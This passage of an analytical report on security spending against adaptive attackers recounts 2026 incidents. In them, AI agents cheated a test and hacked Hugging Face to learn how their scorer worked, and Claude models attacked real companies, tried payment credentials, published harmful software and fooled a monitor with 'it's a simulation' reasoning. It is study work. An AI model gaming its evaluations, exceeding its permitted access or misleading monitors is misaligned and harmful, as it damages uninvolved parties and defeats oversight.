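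ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the practice programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents stuck on these exercises looked for a way to cheat, and within hours they found one that worked on every exercise. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their records and fail any agent that had cheated. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI was running no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. They spent days trying to fool the scorer, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked.

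In effect, the agents ran into a defence that existed only in their reasoning. Their efforts to get round it harmed a company that had no part in the test. This is displacement, although the agents were looking for another route to the same goal, not an easier victim. A count of cheating on the exercises alone would have missed this harm.

The evidence about the agents' motives is weaker than the evidence about events. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, with most interested in both. The researchers had no time to check these classifications in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the researchers can't rule out that it misled them.

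### Claude models that entered real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in its own security tests. Claude was told to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. It was also told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. In seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work, Claude reached real systems.

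Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as the fictional target, assumed it was part of the exercise, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. Four separate runs attacked the same company. Claude Mythos 5 was more persistent. When it needed a phone number and had no money, it tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free workaround and then published harmful software, which 15 outside systems installed.

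Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they could see was a simulation. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had discounted strong evidence that the systems were real. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to avoid oversight. Anthropic was assessing its own models, and METR has agreed to investigate the same incidents independently.

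Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says that METR has documented dozens across the major AI companies. But Anthropic searched 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as serious as its four. None of these counts gives a yearly chance of attack, because only 9.2 million of the records showed any sign of internet access.

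### Would the agents have moved to a weaker victim?

The incidents are good evidence that AI agents will pursue a goal through routes nobody planned, but not that they compare many possible victims and attack the weakest. The agents attacked Hugging Face because of what they thought it might hold. Opus 4.7's victim had the right name, and Mythos 5's 15 victims were whoever happened to install the software. It isn't clear which company the agents would have tried next if Hugging Face had kept them out. The agreed scope of the METR investigation did not cover whether they attacked anyone else.

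Agents may be less particular about the systems they use along the way. Before the main attack, they broke into a computer that someone else was renting from a cloud provider because it gave them more convenient internet access, but many other computers would have served just as well. Since an agent can take whichever is easiest, protecting one may do little more than send the agent to another.

The closest thing to a test of whether blocking an attack displaces it to another target is an experiment in which Anthropic replayed its incidents with a filter that blocks dangerous actions. Once blocked, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company and continued to gather information without attacking anyone new. Mythos 5 often tried again with simple variations, which the filter also blocked. Anthropic ran only a few replays and doesn't know how often Mythos 5 would eventually have got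 through.

### If searching is cheap

One argument is that future agents will make displacement almost complete. Many burglars give up after a failed attempt, but an agent that can examine a site for a few cents has much less reason to stop.

Suppose the company protects five of its ten identical sites. An attacker comes once every five years on average, inspects sites in random order and strikes the first unprotected one. If it finds none before it stops looking, it strikes a protected site and does a tenth as much damage.

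| Sites the attacker is willing to inspect | Yearly saving | Displaced share | Benefit–cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $18,000 | 0% | 6.0 |
| 2 | $8,000 | 58% | 2.7 |
| 3 | $3,000 | 85% | 1.0 |
| 4 | $860 | 96% | 0.3 |
| 6 or more | $0 | 100% | 0 |

An attacker who inspects only one site effectively strikes at random, much like a flood, but one who inspects three brings the benefit–cost ratio down to break-even. A rogue AI agent could defeat the protection through patience rather than brilliance, because computing makes it easy to inspect many sites.

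### If capacity is ample

If AI makes attacks require few resources, one can also argue that displacement will disappear, because an agent with enough copies of itself could attack all ten sites at once.

The game-theory example in which such an attacker restored the ratio to 6.0 assumed that large campaigns were rarer than small ones. That limit might also disappear if attacks took little effort. If the agent struck all ten sites every five years, the company would lose $400,000 a year instead of $40,000. Protecting five sites would then save $180,000 a year, a ratio of about 60, but the ratio is ten times higher only because expected losses without protection are ten times higher.

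So the same $90,000 of protection returns nothing against an agent that searches well but can strike only once, and 60 to one against an agent that can strike everywhere. Which case applies depends on whether attacking one site makes it harder for the agent to attack another. An attack could, for example, use up computing power or money, or raise the risk of detection.

### Computing power, money and fear

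Computing power clearly limited the agents in July. Each had a fixed budget, and agents whose budgets were running out passed their notes to others with more time. Once one agent had found a way into Hugging Face, hundreds dropped other projects to join in, as a capacity-limited attacker would, though they may also have expected the break-in to help everyone. Many runs ended around the start of July 12, including those of every main coordinator investigators identified, and the attack shrank.

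But those limits came from OpenAI, which was paying for the computers. An escaped agent would have to buy or steal its own computing power, and the July agents had already taken over one outside machine. Of the 100 agents whose motives Wijk and colleagues classified, 66 showed interest in getting shared infrastructure or credentials. A rogue agent could therefore start with little capacity and add to it with each success. The benefit–cost ratio for protecting a site would then change during the attack.

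The evidence on money comes from a single case. Mythos 5 could not take one route because it lacked money, but it then found another that was free. This suggests that a shortage of money slows an agent down, but it is weak evidence about an agent that needs thousands of rented computers.

The agents studied by Wijk and colleagues seem to have had little fear of detection. They worried far more about failing the test. They often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but only rarely about hiding from people, and none told a human what was happening. The prospect of being shut down didn't reliably deter them either. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, usually when they had little time left or thought they had already failed.

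Beliefs about permission affected some models more than others. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often, while Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. Unlike with every earlier adversary, the developer also has some control over the agent's goals through training. In simulated coding tasks, Mythos 5 tried to break out of its restricted environment in 59% of runs, compared with 15% for the newer Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about how far simulations predict behaviour in real systems.

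Overall, the 2026 evidence favours treating current agents as capacity-limited, so an analyst should assume low returns from protecting only some of a group of similar targets. This judgement applies to agents running on a developer's computers and could be wrong for an agent with its own computers.

Easier searching for targets may matter sooner when people use AI than when a rogue agent acts on its own. Smith (2025) reported that Anthropic had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds more evidence of criminals and state-linked groups using AI in real attacks, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further operations up to August 2026. Thieves already choose victims by what they can gain, so easier searching should lead fairly directly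 to more displacement, although thieves still risk prison.

### Accidents and deliberate attacks

An AI system can also do harm by accident, for instance through a faulty update. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) compares accidents with deliberate attacks when many financial firms use agents built on the same AI model. The analysis is theoretical and its numbers are illustrative.

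They treat an accident much as engineers treat a flood. A bad update hits every firm at once, so adding firms doesn't spread the risk, but it doesn't make the accident more likely either.

A deliberate attacker chooses between the shared model and a single firm. The shared model is better defended, and attacking it is more likely to bring retaliation, but the prize grows with the number of firms. The attacker prefers it when the number of firms exceeds:

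K* = (extra cost of attacking the shared model + gain from attacking one firm) / gain per firm from attacking the shared model

Suppose attacking the shared model costs an extra $10 million and is worth $500,000 for each firm that uses it, while attacking one firm is worth $1 million. K* is then 22, so the attacker targets a single firm if 20 firms use the model and the shared model if 30 do. In Nagaraj and Lee's own illustration, average harm per agent in the worst 5% of cases stays at 0.75 for accidents regardless of the number of agents. For deliberate attacks, it rises from 0.16 with one agent to 1.15 with a large number.

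They also find that monitoring pushes a deliberate attacker towards whatever the defender can't monitor. Suppose the attacker has a fixed amount of effort to divide between two equally rewarding routes, and that harm on each route grows with the square root of the effort. Monitoring one route cuts the attacker's return there by 63%. Their formula then gives these results, after rounding:

| Route | Harm without monitoring | Harm with monitoring |
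|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Unmonitored | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Total | 1.41 | 1.07 |

The displaced share is 40%, but total harm still falls by a quarter. Nagaraj and Lee put more weight on the rise from 0.71 to 0.94, because they assume that the irreversible damage happens on the unmonitored route. They also show that a defender facing a capable enough attacker should spend nothing on detection. That result depends heavily on formulas that nobody has fitted to data, so cutting a monitoring budget because of it would be rash.

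Most attackers want money and choose soft targets, so records of past incidents are mostly about attackers of this kind. Even with thousands of entries, the records contain little about the rare attacker who wants to bring down the whole system.

The 2026 incidents don't fit fully into either category. A set-up mistake gave the Claude models the opportunity, which makes the incidents look like accidents, but the models then chose their own steps. Unlike Nagaraj and Lee's most dangerous attackers, the agents did not aim to do as much harm as possible. An agent that does harm as a by-product would attack a shared system only if doing so helped with its task, so the number of firms that depend on the system might not matter to it.

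### Defenders can search too

One reply to the argument that AI makes flaws easier to find is that defenders have the same AI and can use it first. They can read their own source code, they don't have to hide, and if they run the same model as the attacker, they will tend to find the same flaws. A defender who fixes everything the model finds could leave an attacker using that model with very few flaws to exploit.

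The difficulty is that the search has to be nearly complete. Suppose that a system has 100 flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in, and that the attacker's chance of finding each remaining flaw is independent of the others:

| Flaws left after repairs | Attacker finds each flaw 5% of the time | Attacker finds each flaw 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% chance of getting in | Almost 100% |
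| 10 | 40% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Fixing 90 flaws more than halves the risk from the weak searcher but barely reduces the risk from the strong one. Most of the benefit against a strong searcher comes from the last few repairs. Repairs help the defender more if both sides tend to find the same flaws, but nobody has good field data on how much their findings overlap.

The evidence on using AI to watch for attacks is mixed. Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, far too many for people to review, and found the four known incidents again. But when Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was a simulation. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Wijk and colleagues had a similar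 problem, as their AI analysts often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Their six days of analysis also used about $400,000 of computing credits.

Adding more monitors may not help much because, as Nagaraj and Lee point out, monitors built on the same model share blind spots. If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, averaging ten monitors leaves 37% of a single monitor's error variance, and averaging a thousand still leaves 30%. They conclude that AI may help defenders more against ordinary attacks but helps attackers more in rare, system-wide ones, unless defenders use it to remove dangerous capabilities in advance.

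Companies also have to install the repair after a flaw is found. If AI finds a flaw that ten companies share and five of them fix it promptly, an agent that inspects three of the ten at random has a 92% chance of finding at least one that still has the flaw.

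## Which spending keeps its value against an attacker that adapts?

A buyer can start from an ordinary benefit–cost ratio and correct it for the attacker's response. The correction depends on how often attacks would come and what share of them would be displaced, and both are hard to know. But the buyer can often work out how rare attacks would have to be, or how large the displaced share, for the costs to exceed the benefits.

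### Converting a ratio

Let R be the benefit–cost ratio a measure would have if attackers ignored it, and d the displaced share. Then:

Adjusted ratio = R × (1 − d)

The measure pays for itself as long as d is below 1 − 1/R.

| Ratio with no response | Adjusted ratio if d is 18%, as for Lojack in Mexico | Adjusted ratio if d is 50% | Highest displaced share at which it still pays |
|---|---|---|---|
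| 4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 75% |
| 6 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 83% |
| 11 | 9.0 | 5.5 | 91% |

A high ratio leaves a lot of room for displacement. But for an attacker, R already contains a guess about how often attacks would come. Break-even analysis avoids the guess by working backwards from the cost:

Attacks per year needed to break even = C / (L × s × A × (1 − d))

Here C is the cost of the measure, L is the loss from a successful attack, s is the share of that loss the measure prevents, and A is the present value of $1 a year over the measure's life.

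Suppose a hospital can pay $400,000 for a system that prevents 90% of the damage from a $2 million attack on its records. The system lasts ten years, so at a 2.2% discount rate A is about 8.9. If one attack came every year, the system would save $16 million, 40 times its cost. At one attack every ten years, R is 4.

| Displaced share | Ratio for society at one attack every ten years | Years between attacks at which it breaks even |
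|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 40 |
| 18% | 3.3 | 33 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 20 |
| 75% | 1.0 | 10 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 4 |

The hospital needs only the top row, because other hospitals bear the displaced losses. A government deciding whether to subsidise the system needs the other rows, but rough estimates are enough. The system is worth buying if officials are confident that an attack would come at least every ten years and that no more than half the losses would move to other hospitals.

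### What the formula leaves out

Attackers can add effort instead of moving. If they bring better tools and the hospital's system now stops only half the damage, R falls from 4 to 2.2, and the largest displaced share the buyer can tolerate falls from 75% to 55%. The buyer has to correct R for this before applying d. If the attackers eventually learn to defeat the system, the buyer also has to shorten the lifetime in A.

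The displaced share also changes with the size of the programme. For the company with ten identical sites, it is 100% while any site remains unprotected and zero once all ten are protected. So the 18% from a scheme covering a few car models in four Mexican states is weak evidence of the share a national scheme would displace.

Finally, d can be negative, as it was for Lojack in American cities, or above 100% when protection sends the attacker somewhere more valuable.

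### The same money against two attackers

The best spending is the kind for which d stays low by design. Take the company with ten $200,000 sites again, and give it $90,000. One possible attacker destroys a single site every five years. Another destroys all ten, but only every 50 years, so both cost the company an average of $40,000 a year. These are the benefit–cost ratios over 50 years at 2.2%:

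| What the $90,000 buys | One site every five years | All ten sites every 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Full protection at five sites, which the attacker can see | 0 | 6.0 |
| Full protection at five sites, which the attacker can't see | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Half-price protection at all ten sites | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Intelligence that stops a quarter of attacks | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Spare equipment that halves the loss at any one site | 6.7 | 0.7 |

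The table uses invented effects for the intelligence and the spare equipment, so it shows how each purchase fares against different attackers, not which purchase is best. Hardening a few visible sites works only against the attacker who strikes everywhere. The spare equipment works only against the attacker who strikes one site, because the company can't send it to ten places at once.

### Recovery spending

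Backups and spare capacity have a low displaced share because an attacker can't avoid them by switching targets. Li and Zhu (2025), in *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, argue that computer security should move toward systems that can keep working during an attack and recover quickly afterwards, because absolute security is neither achievable nor affordable.

Attackers can undermine recovery spending by targeting the backups. A criminal who locks a company's files and demands a ransom has every reason to destroy the copies first. If attackers disable the backups half the time, the benefit–cost ratio of spare equipment falls from 6.7 to 3.3. Benefits still exceed costs until attackers succeed about 85% of the time, so recovery spending can remain worthwhile even when backups are often lost, particularly if the company keeps some copies offline. It doesn't help with irreversible harm, such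 as deaths or the publication of stolen medical records.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out how to divide money between finding flaws before an attacker does and repairing the damage faster afterwards. (In a Stackelberg model one side moves first and the other responds, as in most models of protection.) The defender finds a flaw at rate m, and the attacker searches for the same flaw with as much effort as seems worthwhile. If the attacker gets there first, they profit until the defender shuts them out, which happens at rate μ. Once the attacker has chosen the best level of effort:

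Chance of a break-in = 1 − √(mμ/θ)

Average time compromised = chance of a break-in / μ

θ rises with what the attacker gains per day and falls with the cost of searching. When m × μ reaches θ, the attacker doesn't bother. Faster repair therefore deters attacks too, because it leaves the attacker less time to profit.

In one of their examples, a unit of finding speed costs 1.5, a unit of repair speed costs 2, and a compromise costs the defender 8 per unit of time. Here is the best spending of each kind, with the losses worked out from their formulas:

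| Extra spending on | Amount | Chance of a break-in | Average time compromised | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| Finding flaws | 1.2 | 33% | 0.33 | 3.8 |
| Faster repair | 1.3 | 36% | 0.22 | 3.0 |
| Both | 1.4 | 33% | 0.20 | 3.0 |

Almost all of the gain comes from faster repair, although money spent on finding flaws prevents slightly more break-ins.

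In another example, with cheaper attacks and different prices, the chance of a break-in is 58% whether the defender buys only finding or a mixture of finding and repair. But the average time compromised is 0.58 with finding alone and 0.25 with the mixture. A manager who counted only break-ins would miss that the mixture cuts losses by more than half. By their formula, the attacker's effort rises from 3.0 to 3.9 when the defender buys only finding, and falls to 1.7 with the mixture.

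Majumdar and Chavan chose these numbers for illustration and did not fit them to data. Their attacker can add effort but has no other target, so the model doesn't cover displacement. It also assumes losses grow steadily over time, which suits spying better than an attack that does its damage in the first minute.

### Protecting every target at once

If a rule or default setting protects every target, the attacker has no unprotected one to move to. Compulsory car immobilisers spread slowly, as new cars replaced old ones. Software fixes can spread much faster because they cost almost nothing to copy.

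The programming language PHP runs about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released fixes for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run commands on a web server. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that the maintainers had first given the fixes to the largest web hosts, and that the expected wave of mass break-ins did not come. Customers of those hosts were protected without having to do anything.

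Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reported millions of attempts by 22 October, none of them successful according to German, Dutch and Japanese officials. As with other mass attacks, only a small share of the attacks probably moved to other targets, because the attackers were already trying every server they could. The repairs were only part of the reason the attempts failed, because the flaws were also hard to exploit.

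The patch protects only the servers it is installed on. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* lists official patches for versions 8.2 to 8.5 and none for 8.1 or older. *2,6 millones de hosts todavía corren PHP 7.4 sin soporte* (Blanco, 2026) cites a count of about 2.65 million servers still reporting version 7.4, more than three times the number on 8.2. Each installed patch leaves fewer targets for an attacker who wants as many servers as possible, but it doesn't hinder one who needs only a single server to work from, as the OpenAI agents did in July, until almost everyone has installed it.

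Other flaws also remain after one is found. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reported seven more critical flaws in November, one of which existed because an October repair was incomplete. One repair could protect so many websites because they all had the same flaw, and a bad universal default likewise gives everyone the same weakness.

### Rewriting the software

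Repairs that remove a whole family of flaws are worth far more than repairs that remove one. Suppose, following Majumdar and Chavan's model, that a program has 100 flaws and each test hits one of them at random. Clearing all 100 takes an average of 519 tests if each repair fixes only the flaw that was hit, but 29 if the flaws fall into ten families of ten and each repair fixes a whole family.

Rewriting a program in Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors, is a repair of this sort. Both PHP2Shell flaws were memory errors. Rewrites used to cost too much, but AI has changed that. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, had 535,496 lines of code in another language, Zig. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, says in The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that a rewrite would once have taken a small team a full year. With AI it took 11 days and about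 $165,000 of computing at list prices, according to *The Rustification of Bun*.

That price is roughly 31 cents per line of the original program. It excludes the engineers' time and applies to developers rewriting their own program. A shared program such as PHP is harder to change because thousands of outsiders have built on it. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that a developer saw the first signs of one October flaw in 2024, but the repair stalled for months, partly because every option risked breaking other people's extensions or causing new problems.

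### Testing a costed proposal

In *The Great Refactor* (2025), published by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, Bradley and Sastry propose using AI to rewrite 100 million lines of widely used open-source code in Rust before 2030. They budget $98 million over five years, including $70 million for staff. They estimate the project would save about $2 billion, a benefit–cost ratio of roughly 20.

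The estimate rests on four assumptions: 70% of vulnerabilities are memory errors, attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, each exploited one costs $4.8 million, and fixing one costs $3,000. The $2 billion figure also requires the code to contain about one vulnerability per 1,000 lines, or 100,000 in total. The rewrite would then remove 70,000 memory errors. Attackers would have exploited 350 of them, at a cost of $1.68 billion, and fixing all 70,000 would have cost $210 million.

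The $210 million is doubtful, because the project is justified on the grounds that volunteers don't have time to fix these flaws. Without the $210 million, R is about 17, and the project's benefits exceed its costs until the displaced share reaches 94%.

Bradley and Sastry expect attackers to shift elsewhere, for instance to tricking people into giving them access. They also warn that many organisations are slow to install new software. Neither point enters their estimate, but the procedure can include both by multiplying 17 by the share of users who switch to the new code and by (1 − d):

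| Share of users who switch | No displacement | 50% displaced | 80% displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17 | 8.6 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 8.6 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| 20% | 3.4 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

The project's benefits still exceed its costs under most of these combinations, but the figure of 350 prevented incidents is a guess. A break-even calculation doesn't need that number. Bradley and Sastry cite an estimate that Heartbleed, a memory error disclosed in 2014 in a widely used encryption library, cost at least $500 million. The project would pay for itself if it had a 20% chance of preventing one flaw like that, or about 80% if only half of users switched and half the losses moved elsewhere. That doesn't seem far-fetched for 100 million lines of carefully chosen code.

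The Bun rewrite suggests that Bradley and Sastry's budget should be divided differently. They allow $5 million for AI services, or 5 cents per line. At the Bun rewrite's price per line, the bill would be about $31 million, though AI that works this fast may need fewer engineers to supervise it. The cost of persuading people to switch won't fall with the price of computing, and the table suggests that more of the money should go to persuasion.

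### Acting before the attacker chooses a target

Intelligence and policing can stop attackers before they choose a target, so the benefit doesn't depend on which target they would have picked. Here d is the replacement rate, the share of prevented attacks that someone else carries out instead. If intelligence spending has a benefit–cost ratio of 3.3 before replacement, its benefits exceed its costs until replacement reaches about 70%. Replacement is probably high for drug dealing, where customers are waiting, and lower for a small group with unusual skills.

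The secrecy around the PHP flaws was another measure of this kind. The people who knew the details kept them quiet for about ten weeks while they prepared the repairs. The secrecy protected every website at once, but it only partly worked. Identifying numbers for the flaws leaked two days before the planned release, and Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the earliest attempts to exploit them came on 17 October, before the leak. Whittaker thinks that some skilled attackers either stole the details or found the flaws themselves.

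AI makes it more likely that attackers will find software flaws without help. The security firm Calif reported its attack to the PHP Foundation on 11 August 2026, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. A third company, Wiz, reported another route to it within two weeks. Defenders can expect to find some of the flaws that attackers would find, but a secret flaw may not stay secret for long.

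### Hidden protection

Protection that attackers can't see, like the Lojack transmitters in American cars, shifts only a small share of attacks to other targets because attackers don't know which ones to avoid. It fails when they can easily find out. If five of ten sites are secretly protected, an attacker who gets one attempt hits a protected site half the time. If there is no penalty for failure and the attacker can try three different sites, the chance that all three are protected is about 8%.

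Hidden protection therefore keeps its value when a wrong guess has serious consequences for the attacker, as it did for workshops that took in a car with Lojack. Decoy files and passwords work similarly on computers. Honest users have no reason to touch them, so an intruder who does exposes the whole operation. Li and Zhu describe AI systems that would set such traps automatically and adjust them as the attack unfolds. An AI agent that doesn't fear detection will touch the decoys too, so they still raise an alarm but don't deter it.

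### All-hazards measures

As in the example of fireproofing against an arsonist, savings from accidents set a minimum value that no attacker can displace:

Ratio = ratio from accidents + ratio from attacks × (1 − d)

Suppose a bank spends $100,000 on ways to serve its customers while its website is down. If ordinary faults alone would make that worth $150,000, the benefit–cost ratio is at least 1.5, whatever attackers do. The spending also helps during precautionary shutdowns. According to Constantin, banks in Japan went offline during the PHP scare while officials there knew of no successful attack.

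The argument fails if the bank assumes that protection designed for accidents works equally well against attackers. If a main system and its spare each fail 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, they fail together only 0.01% of the time. But if both run the same software, an attacker who can disable one can probably disable the other soon after. The bank can still count the savings from accidents, but it should count the savings from attacks only if the spare is different enough to survive them.

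### How much anyone has tested

Nobody has measured a displaced share for any of these measures against AI agents. Bengio and colleagues include building societal resilience among the ways to manage AI risk, but warn of an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. In a foreword to their report, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's information technology minister, writes that the world's frameworks for managing these risks are immature and have few quantitative benchmarks.

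Some of the missing numbers are much easier to get than others. A hospital can find out how long it takes to restore its records by switching off the main system one weekend, and Censys counts every hour how many servers have installed the PHP patches. Measuring how many attackers go elsewhere is harder because it requires waiting for attacks and then examining everyone the attackers might have hit.
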